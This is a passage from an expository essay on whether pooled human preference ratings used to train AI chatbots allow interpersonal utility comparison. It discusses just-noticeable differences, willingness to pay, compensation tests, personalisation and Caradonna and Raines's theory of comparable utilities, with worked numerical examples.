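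Argenziano and Gilboa also describe a case where the principle seems unfair. A connoisseur and a beginner are to share two bottles of wine, one excellent and one ordinary. The connoisseur perceives many steps in quality between them and the beginner perceives none, so the connoisseur gets the excellent bottle. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the beginner could learn to notice the difference. Suppose there are two excellent bottles each year. The connoisseur gets 4 noticeable steps of pleasure from one bottle and 1 more from a second. The beginner gets none from a first bottle, but 3 from another a year later. Giving both bottles to the connoisseur every year produces 10 steps over two years, while giving one to each person produces 11.

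This reply doesn't help someone who can't learn. Edgeworth accepted that consequence. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) explains that he built each person's capacity for pleasure into his model and concluded that people with more capacity should get more of the means to pleasure.

A more basic objection is that telling two things apart is different from caring about the difference. An editor may pick the better written of two replies 98% of the time but care little about which one is used. A person may also waver over a difference they care about a lot, as in the earlier example of two long explanations of a tax rule. In *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020), the same utility differences represent both the intensity of a preference and the ease of a comparison. Using them to compare people gives Dina, who read carefully,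 eight times the weight of Emil, who was tired, although they care equally.

The best defence of Edgeworth's principle is to define the unit as the smallest increase in happiness a person can feel, rather than the smallest difference they can detect between options. Ng distinguishes the two and prefers to count happiness. The editor, for example, can easily tell the replies apart but is hardly any happier with the better one. It is much more plausible that the smallest felt increase in happiness matters equally in every life than that the smallest detectable difference does. But we can't count units of happiness from how consistently people choose, so this defence doesn't extend to average Bradley–Terry utility.

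### Willingness to pay

Money is a more obvious candidate for a common unit, since Ana and Ben can both hold pounds. A person's willingness to pay for a change is the most they would give up to get it. Suppose each of the seventy would pay 10p to get A instead of B, and each of the thirty would pay 50p to get B instead of A. B then wins, with a total of £15 to A's £7.

Adding these amounts assumes that a pound is worth the same to everyone. For small sums, a person's gain in utility is their willingness to pay multiplied by the marginal value of income, which is the utility of one extra pound. If two people have the logarithmic utility function used to illustrate Robbins's argument, both with a *k* of 1, an extra pound adds 1/20,000 to the utility of someone on £20,000 a year and 1/200,000 to the utility of someone on £200,000. If the poorer person would pay £2 for a change and the richer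 one would pay £10, the poorer person gains twice as much. But this calculation assumes that both people have the same *k*, which Robbins thought nobody could verify.

Prices do solve the problem of choice noise. Suppose Dina and Emil each value their preferred response at £2 more than the other response. Dina's noise is again 0.5 and Emil's is 4, now measured in pounds. The table shows how often each picks their preferred response when it costs extra.

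| Extra price | Dina | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 98% | 62% |
| £1 | 88% | 56% |
| £2 | 50% | 50% |
| £3 | 12% | 44% |

When the preferred response costs nothing extra, Dina seems to care much more than Emil. But each is equally likely to choose either response when the preferred one costs £2 more, so both are willing to pay £2 for it. A choice model that includes price estimates how sensitive each person is to the response and to the price. Noise shrinks both sensitivities in the same proportion, so dividing one by the other cancels it.

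Comparison data includes no prices, since both responses are free to the rater. A developer could add a price by offering raters a choice between response A alone and response B plus 20p. But crowd workers who will never use the chatbot would probably take the money, however much the difference between A and B matters to users.

### Compensating the people who lose

Kaldor and Hicks's test was meant to avoid judging what a pound is worth to different people. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. With the amounts above, a switch from A to B passes, because the thirty would pay up to £15 in total and the seventy need only £7. But the winners don't have to pay anything in practice, so the losers can still end up worse off.

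In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found that a change and its reversal can both pass the compensation test. Suppose a chatbot company gives out credits for writing help and coding help. Ana prefers one of each to two writing credits, and Ben prefers one of each to two coding credits.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 2 writing | 1 coding |
| Plan Y | 1 writing | 2 coding |

If the company switches from X to Y, Ben could give Ana a coding credit. Ana would then have one of each, which she prefers to what she had under X, and Ben would have what he had before, so the switch passes. The switch back from Y to X also passes, because Ana could give Ben a writing credit. Ben would then have one of each, which he prefers to what he had under Y, and Ana would have what she had before. Scitovsky proposed accepting a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. This removes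 the contradiction but leaves X and Y unranked.

If the winners fully compensate the losers, nobody loses and there is no need to compare people. A developer who gave everyone the gentle response could in principle pay the thirty for putting up with it. But the developer would have to find out who they are and how much they lose, and the thirty would have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

Personalised models are another form of compensation. If the system gives gentle answers to the seventy and blunt answers to the thirty, everyone gets what they prefer, and it no longer matters whose preference is stronger. Aouad and colleagues mention personalised alignment as an alternative to pooling, but note that these methods either need more computation or change the standard training process.

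Personalisation works best when people know what they want and the answer affects only them. In the college example, a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant can't ask the chatbot to mention it, so the system would have to guess who needs to know. A blunt answer about a debt may please the user but hurt their brother. A developer with few labels from each user will probably train one model for a group of similar people, and that model will still pool disagreements within the group.

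Paying raters doesn't solve the problem either, because the people who lose from a pooled model are its users. A crowd worker who prefers blunt answers loses nothing from a gentle model they never use.

### When a common unit exists

Caradonna and Raines start with a case where a physical good provides the unit. Each person's utility is

u = v(amount of the second good) + amount of the first good,

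where the function v can differ from person to person. Economists call such utilities quasilinear. An extra unit of the first good adds 1 to everyone's utility, however much they already have, so a utility gap of 3 is worth three units of that good to anyone.

In their general theory, the unit can be any adjustment that comes in larger and smaller amounts and that we can describe without mentioning anyone's preferences. It must meet two conditions:

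1. Everyone prefers more of it to less.
2. Adding the same amount to two options never changes how anyone ranks them.

Caradonna and Raines call utilities measured in such a unit "comparable." They prove that a planner must rank options by total utility if the planner uses only comparisons in this unit, treats everyone alike, and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions.

They also give a way to check a set of utilities. At every point, some small change must raise everyone's utility at the same rate. This is impossible if two people have the same preferences but one person's utilities are twice the other's. Under this definition, people with identical preferences must therefore have the same utilities, apart from the zero point.

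Money can fail this check even when we measure everyone's gains at the same prices. In one example, three households with incomes of 1, 1 and 2 buy two goods, fuel and food. The richest household spends 80% of its income on fuel, and the others spend 20% and 50%. A government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good. The table shows the total loss in two units. The first is a valid common unit, based on equal percentage increases in everything a household consumes. The second is money, measured as the amount a household would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is.

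| | Loss in the common unit | Loss in money |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on fuel | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| Tax on food | 0.88 | 1.31 |

The fuel tax is better in the common unit, but the food tax is better in money. The money total gives the richest household 2.5 to 3 times the weight of the others for the same percentage loss. Caradonna and Raines show that no common unit could justify adding these money amounts. They note that the economist Paul Samuelson called such sums a "perversion" in 1974.

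When people's preferences between gambles satisfy the expected-utility axioms, a shift of probability from one outcome to another can be the common unit. Ana's utilities are 0 for no answer, 0.7 for B, 0.8 for A and 1 for a perfect answer, while Ben's are 0, 0.9, 0.1 and 1. On these scales, moving probability from no answer to a perfect answer helps both equally. Moving it from A to a perfect answer adds 0.2 per unit of probability for Ana and 0.9 for Ben, so making this second shift count equally for both requires giving Ana 4.5 times Ben's weight. The table shows the results for seventy people like Ana and thirty like Ben.

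| Probability moves from | Ana's weight relative to Ben's | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| No answer to a perfect answer | 1 | B |
| No answer to A | 0.125 | B |
| A to a perfect answer | 4.5 | A |

All three shifts are valid common units, and the first gives relative utilitarianism. Caradonna and Raines trace the undetermined weights in Harsanyi's theorem to this choice between units. They state that comparable utilities need not reflect how much people actually feel, so their test can show that a comparison between Ana and Ben is consistent, but not that it is correct.

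### What a reward dataset would need

If A and B are the only options, the hundred raters have no common unit. Any shift of probability from B to A pleases seventy of them and displeases thirty, so it fails the first condition. To provide a common unit, the dataset would have to include another change that everyone likes and that can vary in amount, such as more money, a better chance of a perfect answer or a shorter wait.

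Raters would also have to weigh this change against the difference between the responses, a trade-off that ordinary comparison data doesn't include. For example, a developer could ask them to choose between response A now and response B after ten seconds, then vary the delay until each rater was equally likely to pick either. The developer would need to record which rater made each choice and check that adding the same delay to both responses didn't change anyone's preference.

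Even a dataset that passed could support opposite conclusions, depending on the unit. Suppose each of the seventy would wait 10 extra seconds or pay 1p to get A instead of B, while each of the thirty would wait 20 extra seconds or pay 10p to get B instead of A. If both seconds and pence meet the conditions, A wins by 700 seconds to 600, but B wins by 300p to 70p. The results differ because the seventy value a second at 0.1p and the thirty value it at 0.5p, so the developer has to decide whether a second or a penny should count equally for everyone.
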